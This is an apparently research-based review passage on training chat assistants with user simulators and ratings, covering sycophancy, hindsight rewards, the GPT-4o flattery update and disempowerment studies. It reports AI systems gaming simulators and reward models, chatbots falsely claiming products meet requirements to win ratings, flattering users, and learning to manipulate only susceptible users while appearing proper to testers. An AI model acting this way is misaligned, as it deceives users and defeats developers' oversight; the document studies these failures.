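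*SimulatorArena* (2025) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that simulators with detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluation. Training is a harder test of a simulator, though, because the assistant adapts to whatever the simulator does.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this directly. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model given the role-playing prompt from Wu and colleagues. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. Then 283 people wrote with two of the assistants side by side, choosing a response at each turn.

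| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played users, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the simulator based on real messages, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the simulator based on real messages, against the one trained with role-played users | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

In Suh and colleagues' study, training with role-played users made no measurable difference to real users. This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues' study with 201 people, but the methods differed. Suh and colleagues had AI judges score whole conversations and did not use the look-ahead formula. Their participants compared single responses, which may undervalue an assistant that asks questions, while Wu and colleagues' participants rated an assistant after using it for many turns. The result is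 therefore stronger evidence against the simulator than against look-ahead rewards.

Better role-playing helped somewhat. On a benchmark of real requests, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator beat the untrained assistant 55.4% of the time. This rose to 59.9% when simulated conversations began with a real user's message, and to 61.3% when the simulator was also given varied personalities. The assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real messages won 68.4% of the time. That simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and negligible in mathematics and coding, where success depends less on how the user behaves.

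Using a larger language model did not reliably improve simulated users that relied on role-play, but it did improve those trained on real messages. A more capable model may write more fluently without writing more like a person.

A simulator trained on real messages can still do poorly on some tasks. UserLM-8B, also trained on WildChat, scored only 62.0 for similarity to people in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, below most of the general-purpose models in the same comparison. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to difficulty following complex role-playing instructions. Suh and colleagues also expect a simulator trained on open-ended chats to perform poorly in customer service.

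The simulated user also becomes less believable as the assistant improves, because the assistant's new responses lead to conversations unlike any in the simulator's training data. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But a simulation that short can miss the benefit of a question that helps five turns later.

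### Gaming the simulator and the score

An assistant can also learn tricks that work only on the user simulator it trains with. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this "user-simulator hacking". The researchers trained agents with two settings of the same simulator, one that wrote nearly the same message each time and one that varied more. With the repetitive setting, the training reward stayed high, but performance with a different simulator rose and then fell. With the varied setting, performance held steady or improved, and eventually overtook that of the agent trained with the repetitive setting.

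Suh and colleagues found a similar gap. The assistant trained with the basic role-played user scored 88.5 out of 100 with that user and 72.9 with the simulator trained on real messages. The assistant trained with that simulator scored 88.7 with the role-played user and 82.5 with the simulator. Testing an assistant with a simulator it wasn't trained with is therefore an easy check, though it can't replace a test with people.

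Developers might try to train the simulator itself to sound human, but it can learn to game its naturalness score too. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), simulators learned within 75 training steps to get top scores for naturalness by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. The researchers responded by retraining the scoring model at regular intervals.

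The score for the assistant's side has the same weakness. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, an October 2026 paper, describes a counselling assistant whose reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' choices. In ordinary single-response training, the reward kept rising while the assistant's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the end. About 60% of its responses eventually began with "Okay".

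The researchers trained the assistant in conversations with a simulated patient, where it gave up to four responses, and rewarded the average score of those responses. Some of the same tricks reappeared. The researchers thought the reward model might detect repetition once its input included the assistant's earlier responses, but the benchmark score again rose and then fell.

After the reward model was retrained on about 15,000 pairs that targeted the known tricks, the assistant found others. It worked better to have another language model look for new tricks every five training steps and add penalties for them. In single-response training, this raised the final benchmark score from 3.37 to 3.80.

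The reward in the experiment with simulated patients didn't measure whether the patient was better off by the end, so the experiment doesn't test a score based on results. Passing a program's tests is harder to fake than pleasing a reward model, so the task-success part of Wu and colleagues' formula probably offers some protection. Their AI judge is easier to game. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained to imitate human conversation, with a small AI judge scoring them, began to add padding and unnecessary clarifying questions.

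### Learning to revise an answer

Later turns help little if the assistant cannot use them. In the 2025 study *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, models often repeated one wrong answer five times. The paper's explanation is that training on single attempts concentrates the model's probability on one answer. If that answer has a probability of 90%, two independent attempts will match at least 0.9² = 81% of the time. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of distinct answers across attempts fell from 38.0% to 15.4% after such training.

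The researchers then trained models on up to five attempts, with a message such as "try again" after each wrong answer. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 88.5% of mathematics problems within five attempts, compared with 79.7% after single-attempt training. Its accuracy on the first attempt did not fall. When the reward also halved with each further attempt, the model needed roughly 10% fewer attempts.

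This training avoids both of the problems above because the user's message hardly varies and a program can check the answer. For the same reason, it provides little evidence about advice or writing, where training relies on people's choices. The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

### Who sets the weights

Scoring help with a letter or a travel plan requires deciding how much quality, length and engagement should each count, and in Wu and colleagues' formula the developers decide. An assistant that fails the task but gets full marks from the judge scores the same as one that succeeds but gets no marks from the judge.

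On the document task, training raised the BLEU score from 0.32 to 0.37, which adds about 0.05 to the reward under the formula. Conversations became about 500 tokens shorter, which adds another 0.05. The judge's rating of engagement rose from 0.46 to 0.92, which adds 0.46. If the judge scored similarly during training, engagement accounted for over 80% of the improvement in the reward.

Changing the weights can change which response wins. Suppose an immediate draft leads to a document with a quality of 0.33 after 1,500 tokens and a judge's score of 0.4, while asking a question first leads to a quality of 0.36 after 2,500 tokens and a judge's score of 0.9. With λ at 0.0001, asking wins by 1.01 to 0.58. Without the judge's score, the draft wins by 0.18 to 0.11. A user with only ten minutes might prefer the formula that omits the judge's score, while one who enjoys discussing the work might prefer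 the formula that includes it.

The cap on the length penalty is another such choice. In coding and mathematics, the penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens. Even the trained assistant wrote about 2,370 tokens in an average mathematics conversation, so in many complete conversations, writing more would not have increased the penalty.

The simulated user, rather than a separate judge, could give the score. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that assistants trained on the simulator's own satisfaction ratings did better than those scored by an outside AI judge, and needed much less computing. The developer then doesn't have to choose explicit weights, but the ratings depend on weights that nobody has written down. The ratings may also be too high, since Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated service agents higher than people did on human-likeness and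 willingness to use them again.

Human judgments and automatic checks can differ even on whether a task succeeded. In the same study, an automatic check compared the final state of a database with the expected one. Of the conversations that failed this check, people considered 70.6% successful. Of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement comes from flaws in the check and from requests that the agent was right to refuse. The people were also only playing customers, so a wrong booking had no consequences for them.

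## Satisfaction at the time and benefit afterwards

When a conversation ends, the user knows how it went but usually not what will come of it. The student who asked about working on a visa may be very pleased with a confident wrong answer, and learn that it was wrong only when the immigration office writes three months later. An immediate rating is one the user gives before knowing how things turned out, such as a thumbs-up under a response or a score at the end of the chat. If the student scores the conversation after the letter arrives, that is a hindsight rating.

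Benefit is how much better off the conversation left the user, and neither score measures it directly. If immediate ratings tracked benefit closely, developers could train on them and ignore later outcomes. Several studies have measured both how much people liked an assistant and how it affected them.

### Advice about a quarrel

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog post about agreeable chatbots, describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each of 438 people chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the person's views, one challenged them, and one was a popular chatbot with its ordinary settings.

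People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

Hall and Hart did not test what anyone had learned, so "learned more" is also an opinion given at the end of a chat. The experiment also doesn't show whether anybody's relationship improved. It does show that the wording of the question matters, because asking "would you use this again?" favours the validating chatbot and asking "did you learn anything?" favours the challenging one. Users can answer either question in the same few seconds.

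Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what people intended to do next. They first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 Reddit posts about conflicts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

They then ran three experiments. In two, people imagined being the writer of such a post and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The table shows, in points on a seven-point scale, how much higher or lower people scored on each measure when the assistant endorsed their actions than when it disapproved.

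| Measure | Imagined conflict, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined conflict, second experiment (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the assistant's responses | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

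People also trusted the assistant that endorsed them more. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those it had endorsed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted the source less and rated the reply lower, but the reply changed their view of the conflict just as much.

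Fewer apologies are a loss only if the user owed one. Reddit's readers judged that the user did in the imagined conflicts, but the live chats included only the user's account of the conflict. The experiments also had no neutral assistant for comparison, because people tended to take neutral replies as agreement. The differences in the table could therefore come from endorsement making people surer of themselves, disapproval making them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions shortly after the conversation, not whether they later reconciled with the other person.

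Even so, people rated the endorsing reply higher in all three experiments, including the two in which most outside readers would have called it bad advice. Datasets of users' choices show a similar preference for agreement. The experiments also show that agreement can change what people plan to do.

### Programmers' sense of their own speed

The benefit of AI help is easier to measure in programming, where tasks can be timed, than in advice about a quarrel, which there is no agreed way to score. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and the others had one of seven models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window.

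The table combines the typing and chat versions of each model, except where a measure applies to only one. People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average.

| Model | Change in time per task | Typing suggestions accepted | Chat responses copied from | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.19 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
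| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.09 |

The larger CodeLlama model was the least popular of the three by every measure, but people who chatted with it finished tasks 22.8% faster than those who chatted with the smaller one (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%).

Some of the other differences could be due to chance. Only GPT-3.5's time saving over working alone was statistically clear, and no model clearly increased the number of tasks people completed. But on this evidence, a developer who chose between the two CodeLlama models by asking users would have chosen the one that people worked more slowly with.

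Participants' comments suggest why they disliked the larger model. The suggestions it made as they typed often ignored the surrounding code or were in the wrong programming language, and its chat responses took about ten seconds to arrive, twice as long as the other models'. The extra five seconds are annoying but hardly matter in a task that takes six minutes.

Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted code was still there 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Code from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama model remained more often than code from the smaller one, and these results fit the timings better than the acceptance rates do. People often accept a suggestion just to see it properly and then delete it, so checking again within a minute gave a better measure than acceptance alone.

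Experienced programmers can misjudge the benefit too. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A virtual coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

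Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%, but the tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

The developers' opinion hardly changed after they did the work. They did some tasks with AI and some without, but nobody did the same task both ways, so they couldn't see how long a task would have taken the other way. They may also have judged time by effort, because an hour of reviewing an AI's code may feel shorter than an hour of writing code.

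The slowdown result applies to early 2025. METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers had come to prefer AI so strongly that it affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

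METR thinks developers were probably benefiting more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier. But it warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable, so the gap between how much they think AI helps and how much it measurably helps is still a reason for caution.

### Cases where people like what helps them

Satisfaction and benefit often go together. GPT-3.5 was the most popular model in the table and saved the most time. Mozannar and colleagues later added GPT-4o, which they offered only as a chat assistant. It had the highest helpfulness rating of any model, 6.9, and saved about 60 seconds per task. In Wu and colleagues' study of 201 writers, people using the assistant that asked better questions were more satisfied and finished sooner.

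In these cases, users could see much of what mattered. A programmer can run the code and see whether it passes its tests, and a writer can read the finished document. People judge less well when they have to compare what happened with an alternative, such as doing the same task with a different assistant, or when the important facts lie outside the conversation. Somebody in a quarrel doesn't know how the other person will react, and being told they are right is pleasant whether or not it is true.

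Users also often get their information about what they can't see from the assistant itself. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment at Penn State in which people trusted a chatbot more when its manner was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for checking the information made people more sceptical. Without such a check, an assistant can earn a good rating just by raising the user's expectations.

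### Replacing the forecast with an outcome

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting the rating later, when the assistant can no longer raise it in this way. Real outcomes take time and may hurt people, so the researchers use a language model to simulate what the user does after the conversation and how it turns out. The look-ahead rewards for clarifying questions covered only the conversation itself.

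The researchers define the user's utility as the sum of the benefits that follow the conversation, with later benefits counting for less. They then distinguish two ways of estimating it:

- **Foresight value** is the average utility over the outcomes the user believes are likely when the conversation ends.
- **Hindsight value** is the average utility over the outcomes predicted by a world model, which is a simulator that does not rely on what the assistant told the user.

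An invented example shows the difference. A shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but the shop's listing doesn't give the resolution. Thirty percent of televisions listed without a resolution have 8K. Buying a television is worth 1 to the shopper if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0.

| What the assistant says | Shopper's belief that it is 8K | What the shopper does | Benefit the shopper expects | Average real benefit |
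|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The listing doesn't say" | 30% | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes, it's 8K" | 95% | Buys it | 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.90 | 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 |

An immediate rating depends on the benefit the shopper expects, so training on such ratings rewards the false claim. In hindsight, the honest response has a value 0.40 higher. The false claim affects the hindsight value only by getting the shopper to buy the television. The assistant should be held responsible for that effect because the shopper bears the consequences of the purchase.

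Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulator makes mistakes, as long as the assistant's claims don't influence those mistakes. Training then doesn't reward the assistant for giving the user a more optimistic impression, because that impression doesn't determine the score.

An inaccurate simulator can still reward bad advice. If its estimate were that 60% of these televisions had 8K resolution, the purchase would score 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20, and the false claim would again score higher than the honest response. Keeping the simulator independent prevents the assistant from inflating the forecast, but the training still depends on the simulator's accuracy.

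### The shopping experiment

The researchers trained chatbots to advise on restaurants, online courses and shopping for products such as televisions and laptops. In each case, the chatbot was given a table describing three options, while the user saw little of it and had to ask. Some entries were missing, so the honest answer was sometimes that the information wasn't available.

For each of the three settings, the researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons from a simulated user, played by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. This user talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy, and compared the service with that of another conversation. In the ordinary method, which the researchers call RLHF although no people took part in the training, the user made the comparison right after deciding. In RLHS, the user first learned something about how the purchase had turned out.

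They measured the real benefit of each conversation, which they call true utility, by a simple rule:

- If the user buys nothing, U = 0.
- If the product does not meet the user's requirement, U = −1.
- If it does, U = lowest price of any suitable option / price the user paid.

If the shop has two televisions with 8K resolution, at $800 and $1,000, buying the $800 one gives U = 1 and buying the $1,000 one gives U = 0.8. Buying a television without 8K gives U = −1 at any price.

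As training on immediate ratings continued, the simulated users' satisfaction rose but their true utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a user that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility rose together, and a chatbot trained on them told the user that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

The researchers then tested two 8-billion-parameter chatbots on 200 people, about 100 for each. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and saw a list of products whose features were hidden. They could ask about the feature or the price, and then bought something or left. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which measured regret.

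| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) | Trained on hindsight ratings (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are so close that chance could easily explain the difference, so a company comparing the two chatbots by satisfaction at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the second. But people who used the first chatbot would have done better, on average, to buy nothing, which has a utility of zero. Their ratings fell by more than a point once they knew what they had bought, while the other group's ratings hardly changed.

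In this study, people who were more satisfied at the end of a chat with the RLHS chatbot also tended to have made better purchases (p = 0.0005). Among people who used the other chatbot, the researchers found no significant relationship between satisfaction and purchase quality (p = 0.47).

How well immediate ratings predict later benefit therefore depends on the assistant as well as the user. A shopper who likes a truthful chatbot's answer has usually found something suitable, but if the chatbot sometimes makes things up, the shopper may like the answer only because it sounded good. A developer might find that immediate ratings match later results and start training on them, but the training could then produce an assistant for which the two no longer match.

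The training also affected answers unrelated to shopping. On tests of how often a model makes up facts, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings. The corresponding sycophancy scores, where lower is better, were 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667. These changes are small, but they suggest that training a chatbot to be honest with shoppers can also make it somewhat more honest on other topics.

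### Harder outcomes to simulate

The simulator can easily tell whether a shopper who wanted a television with 8K resolution got one. Advice about a quarrel is much harder to score, because the simulator would have to predict how another person will take an apology. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested often sided with users who other people thought were wrong. A simulator built from such a model might also predict that the quarrel will turn out well for the user, and so reward the assistant for encouraging the user.

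Liang and colleagues acknowledge that asking a simulator one simple question may not capture a situation that unfolds in several stages. For instance, a decision to leave a job affects later offers, savings and where the person lives, and each of these affects the next.

The assistants were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and people judged them only after training. During training, one language model played the shopper, predicted the outcome and compared the conversations. This model still had access to the conversation when it gave its hindsight judgement, so it might have rated a charming assistant somewhat higher even after a poor purchase. A more capable assistant might exploit this further.

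The test with people was also simpler than real shopping. Participants chose from set questions, the chatbots' answers had been prepared in advance, and nobody could look up a product on the manufacturer's website. People spending their own money might check more carefully and so give a better immediate rating, or they might mind a bad purchase more and give a lower rating in hindsight.

The second rating also missed some mistakes. People who bought nothing learned nothing new before they rated the chatbot again, so if it had wrongly told them that no product was suitable, they never found out, even though they had lost a purchase worth up to 1 on the utility scale. Buyers learned whether the product met their requirement but not whether they could have had it for less. The researchers trained some chatbots with "oracle hindsight", in which the simulated user learns everything about the options,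 though real customers rarely do.

### Waiting for real outcomes

Developers could avoid simulation by asking users again later. This can work when the wait is short and there is a good measure of the result. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment in which students chatted with a supportive AI friend, texted another student they didn't know, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers measured loneliness with a standard questionnaire before the study and again on day 15, so they could compare the effects of the activities, which they could not have done with ratings after each chat.

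Waiting becomes less practical as the outcome gets further away. The cover letter may take a month to produce an interview, and a choice of career may take years to judge. Many users won't answer a question about a conversation they had months ago, and those who do may be the ones whose results were especially good or bad. By then the developer may also have replaced the assistant several times, so the ratings would be of advice from a version nobody uses any more.

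Some benefits never become visible to users, however long they wait. The developers in METR's study had finished their tasks and seen the results, but still got the direction of AI's effect wrong because they never saw how the same tasks would have gone without it. Simulation has an advantage over experience here because a simulator can play the same user twice, once with each response, and show a judge both outcomes.

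People who see the outcome may still draw the wrong lesson from it. Psychologists call the habit of judging a decision by its result "outcome bias". For example, an applicant can send an excellent letter, lose the job because the manager hired a relative, and then blame the assistant that helped with the letter.

If luck affects all responses equally, it only makes the ratings noisy. Suppose one letter gets an interview 30% of the time and another 20% of the time. If one applicant sends each, only the better letter will get an interview 24% of the time, only the worse one will 14% of the time, and they will do equally well the other 62%. A developer would need about 290 applicants per letter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a simulator has the odds roughly right, the developer can instead simulate the same case many times and average the outcomes.

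More data does not help if people notice some kinds of failure more than others. Someone the assistant encourages to apply for a difficult job will find out if the employer turns them down, but someone it talks out of applying will never learn that they would have got the job, so they have nothing to complain about. Hindsight ratings from these two people could teach an assistant to discourage applicants, just as immediate ratings could teach it to raise their hopes.

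## What users' approval rewards over many conversations

Someone who talks to an assistant every day has more chances to learn whether its advice was good than someone who asks for one cover letter and may never find out. If the assistant praises every plan, some of those plans will fail, and the user may learn to discount the praise and rate it lower. Repeated use could correct the faults of immediate ratings in this way. It could also make them worse if people grow attached to an assistant that pleases them while it gradually harms parts of their lives they don't connect with it, such as their friendships.

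### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user made fun of the flattery by proposing to open a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

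OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not say what the primary signal was.

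Adding a thumbs signal to the reward can change the assistant's behaviour even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. An honest response scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the total reward is the primary score plus w times the thumbs score, the honest response leads by 0.3 − 0.7w, so training favours the flattering response once w exceeds about 0.43.

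Thumbs also differ from choices between two responses. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks. The simplest such model gives each response a score s and sets

P(thumbs-up) = σ(s),

so the loss is −log σ(s) after a thumbs-up and −log(1 − σ(s)) after a thumbs-down. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this one has a fixed zero, at which a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down are equally likely. But the zero describes only the people who click. If 1,000 people read a response, 20 click thumbs-up and 10 click thumbs-down, the model learns that two-thirds of people approve, although 970 expressed no opinion. Lambert notes that people usually click thumbs-down in frustration, and wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up.

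A user who liked a flattering response never saw an honest one to compare it with. Different people also rate responses to different messages, so the reward model can give high scores to features that accompany approval without causing it. If people who share good news click thumbs-up more often, and the assistant usually congratulates them, the reward model may score congratulations highly in any conversation.

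### The launch decision

Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between side-by-side responses, and usage patterns. The results were good, as were those of most of the automated evaluations. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because the users in the test liked it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

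Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, reported that the company had tested several candidates. Users preferred the responses of one that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI said its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, so the two accounts differ on how specific the warning was.

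The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But that version was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic.

The case is good evidence that users' approval can rise while an assistant gets worse by its developer's standards. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI described no experiment that removed them one at a time. The case is weaker still as evidence about training on choices between two responses. Such choices helped the update pass its tests, but OpenAI did not name them as a cause of the sycophancy.

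Users complained about the flattery within two days. One flattering reply can seem warm, but a user who gets ten in a row, or sees other people's screenshots, may realise that the praise carries no information. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so they don't show that most people had changed their minds.

Some people in the field suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose, to keep people using it. Lambert thinks it was an error in training and evaluation, and reports that leading people who train models' behaviour are not thinking about user retention. The people who trained the model may not have aimed for daily visits, but according to later reporting, the people who chose between candidate models did look at them.

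In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, it announced in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. These changes will help only if long-term users can tell whether an assistant has been good for them.

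### Thumbs on Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that might leave users less able to see their situation clearly or act on their own values. They studied 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential harm, which they call disempowerment potential:

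- **Reality distortion potential:** the conversation could lead the user to believe something false. For example, the assistant confirms that a colleague is plotting against the user, on the user's word alone.
- **Value judgment distortion potential:** the user hands over a moral judgement, for instance by asking whether they are a good person and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over a decision or action that depends on their values, such as what to write to a partner when ending a relationship.

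Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Reality distortion potential was the most common, at 0.076%. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

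These figures measure potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows whether harm occurred. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted for them and then written that "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret a message don't go back to the chatbot to say so.

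The researchers then took a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. The pattern held across topics, so it isn't just because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

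Where harm seemed to have occurred, users who showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values gave a thumbs-up much less often than average, while those who had adopted false beliefs gave one more often than average.

The way the researchers detected harm may explain part of this division. They identified unwanted actions largely by users' expressions of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret about following the advice is unlikely to click thumbs-up. They identified false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which people make when they are pleased. But a developer who trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has the same difficulty. The ratings reflect harms that users notice, and training on them rewards the assistant for persuading users of something false.

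Users rated whole conversations rather than single responses, but this did not remove the problem, because each conversation had already changed the beliefs of the user who rated it.

Sharma and colleagues point out several limits. They don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful response. People choose whether to rate, so the ratings may overrepresent conversations that went unusually well or badly. The study covers one company's assistant. It looks at each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person who returns every day. The classifiers also make mistakes. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

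In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers couldn't determine why. New models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have begun to leave ratings.

### Whether a reward model shares the preference

A developer's reward model usually learns from more than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so its scores may not reflect the preference found in those ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses.

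The researchers first had a model write 3,600 conversations in which the last message invited a disempowering response, for example by asking the assistant to make a decision for the user. They kept the 360 that most often drew such responses from a model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each of these, and another model marked which were disempowering. The researchers then measured how often the response the reward model scored highest was disempowering, when it chose from between one and 32 responses.

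Suppose half of the possible responses to a prompt are disempowering, and a reward model picks one of 32 sampled responses. If its scores were unrelated to whether a response was disempowering, it would pick a disempowering one half the time, regardless of the number of samples. If it always avoided disempowering responses when it could, it would pick one only when all 32 were disempowering, about once in four billion tries.

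The standard reward model behaved much more like the first of these. Giving it more responses to choose from did not substantially change the rate. This result is better than the thumbs data would suggest, because the reward model did not strongly favour disempowering responses. But an assistant that already tends to make people's decisions for them would keep doing so after training with this reward model.

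The test has limits too. Real users seldom send 360 such difficult messages in a row, and the model that marked the responses sometimes marked the same advice differently depending on whether the response added a phrase like "but you know best". Reinforcement learning can push an assistant further towards high scores than picking the best of 32 responses does, so a preference too small to detect in this test could still matter in training.

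### When only a few users are susceptible

A low average rate of harm can hide a high rate among a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded it. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behave properly with everyone else.

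This follows from averaging the reward over users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation, and a manipulative response scores one point higher than an honest one with them and one point lower with everyone else. An assistant that manipulated every user would lose 0.96 points on average, so training would discourage it. An assistant that manipulated only the susceptible users would gain 0.02 points on average. The gain is small, but the objective contains no penalty for this behavior, and the assistant can often tell which group a user belongs to from what they write.

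This behaviour is also hard to detect. A developer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no susceptible user. The testers are unlikely to be susceptible, and an A/B test that reports average satisfaction would show a slight improvement.

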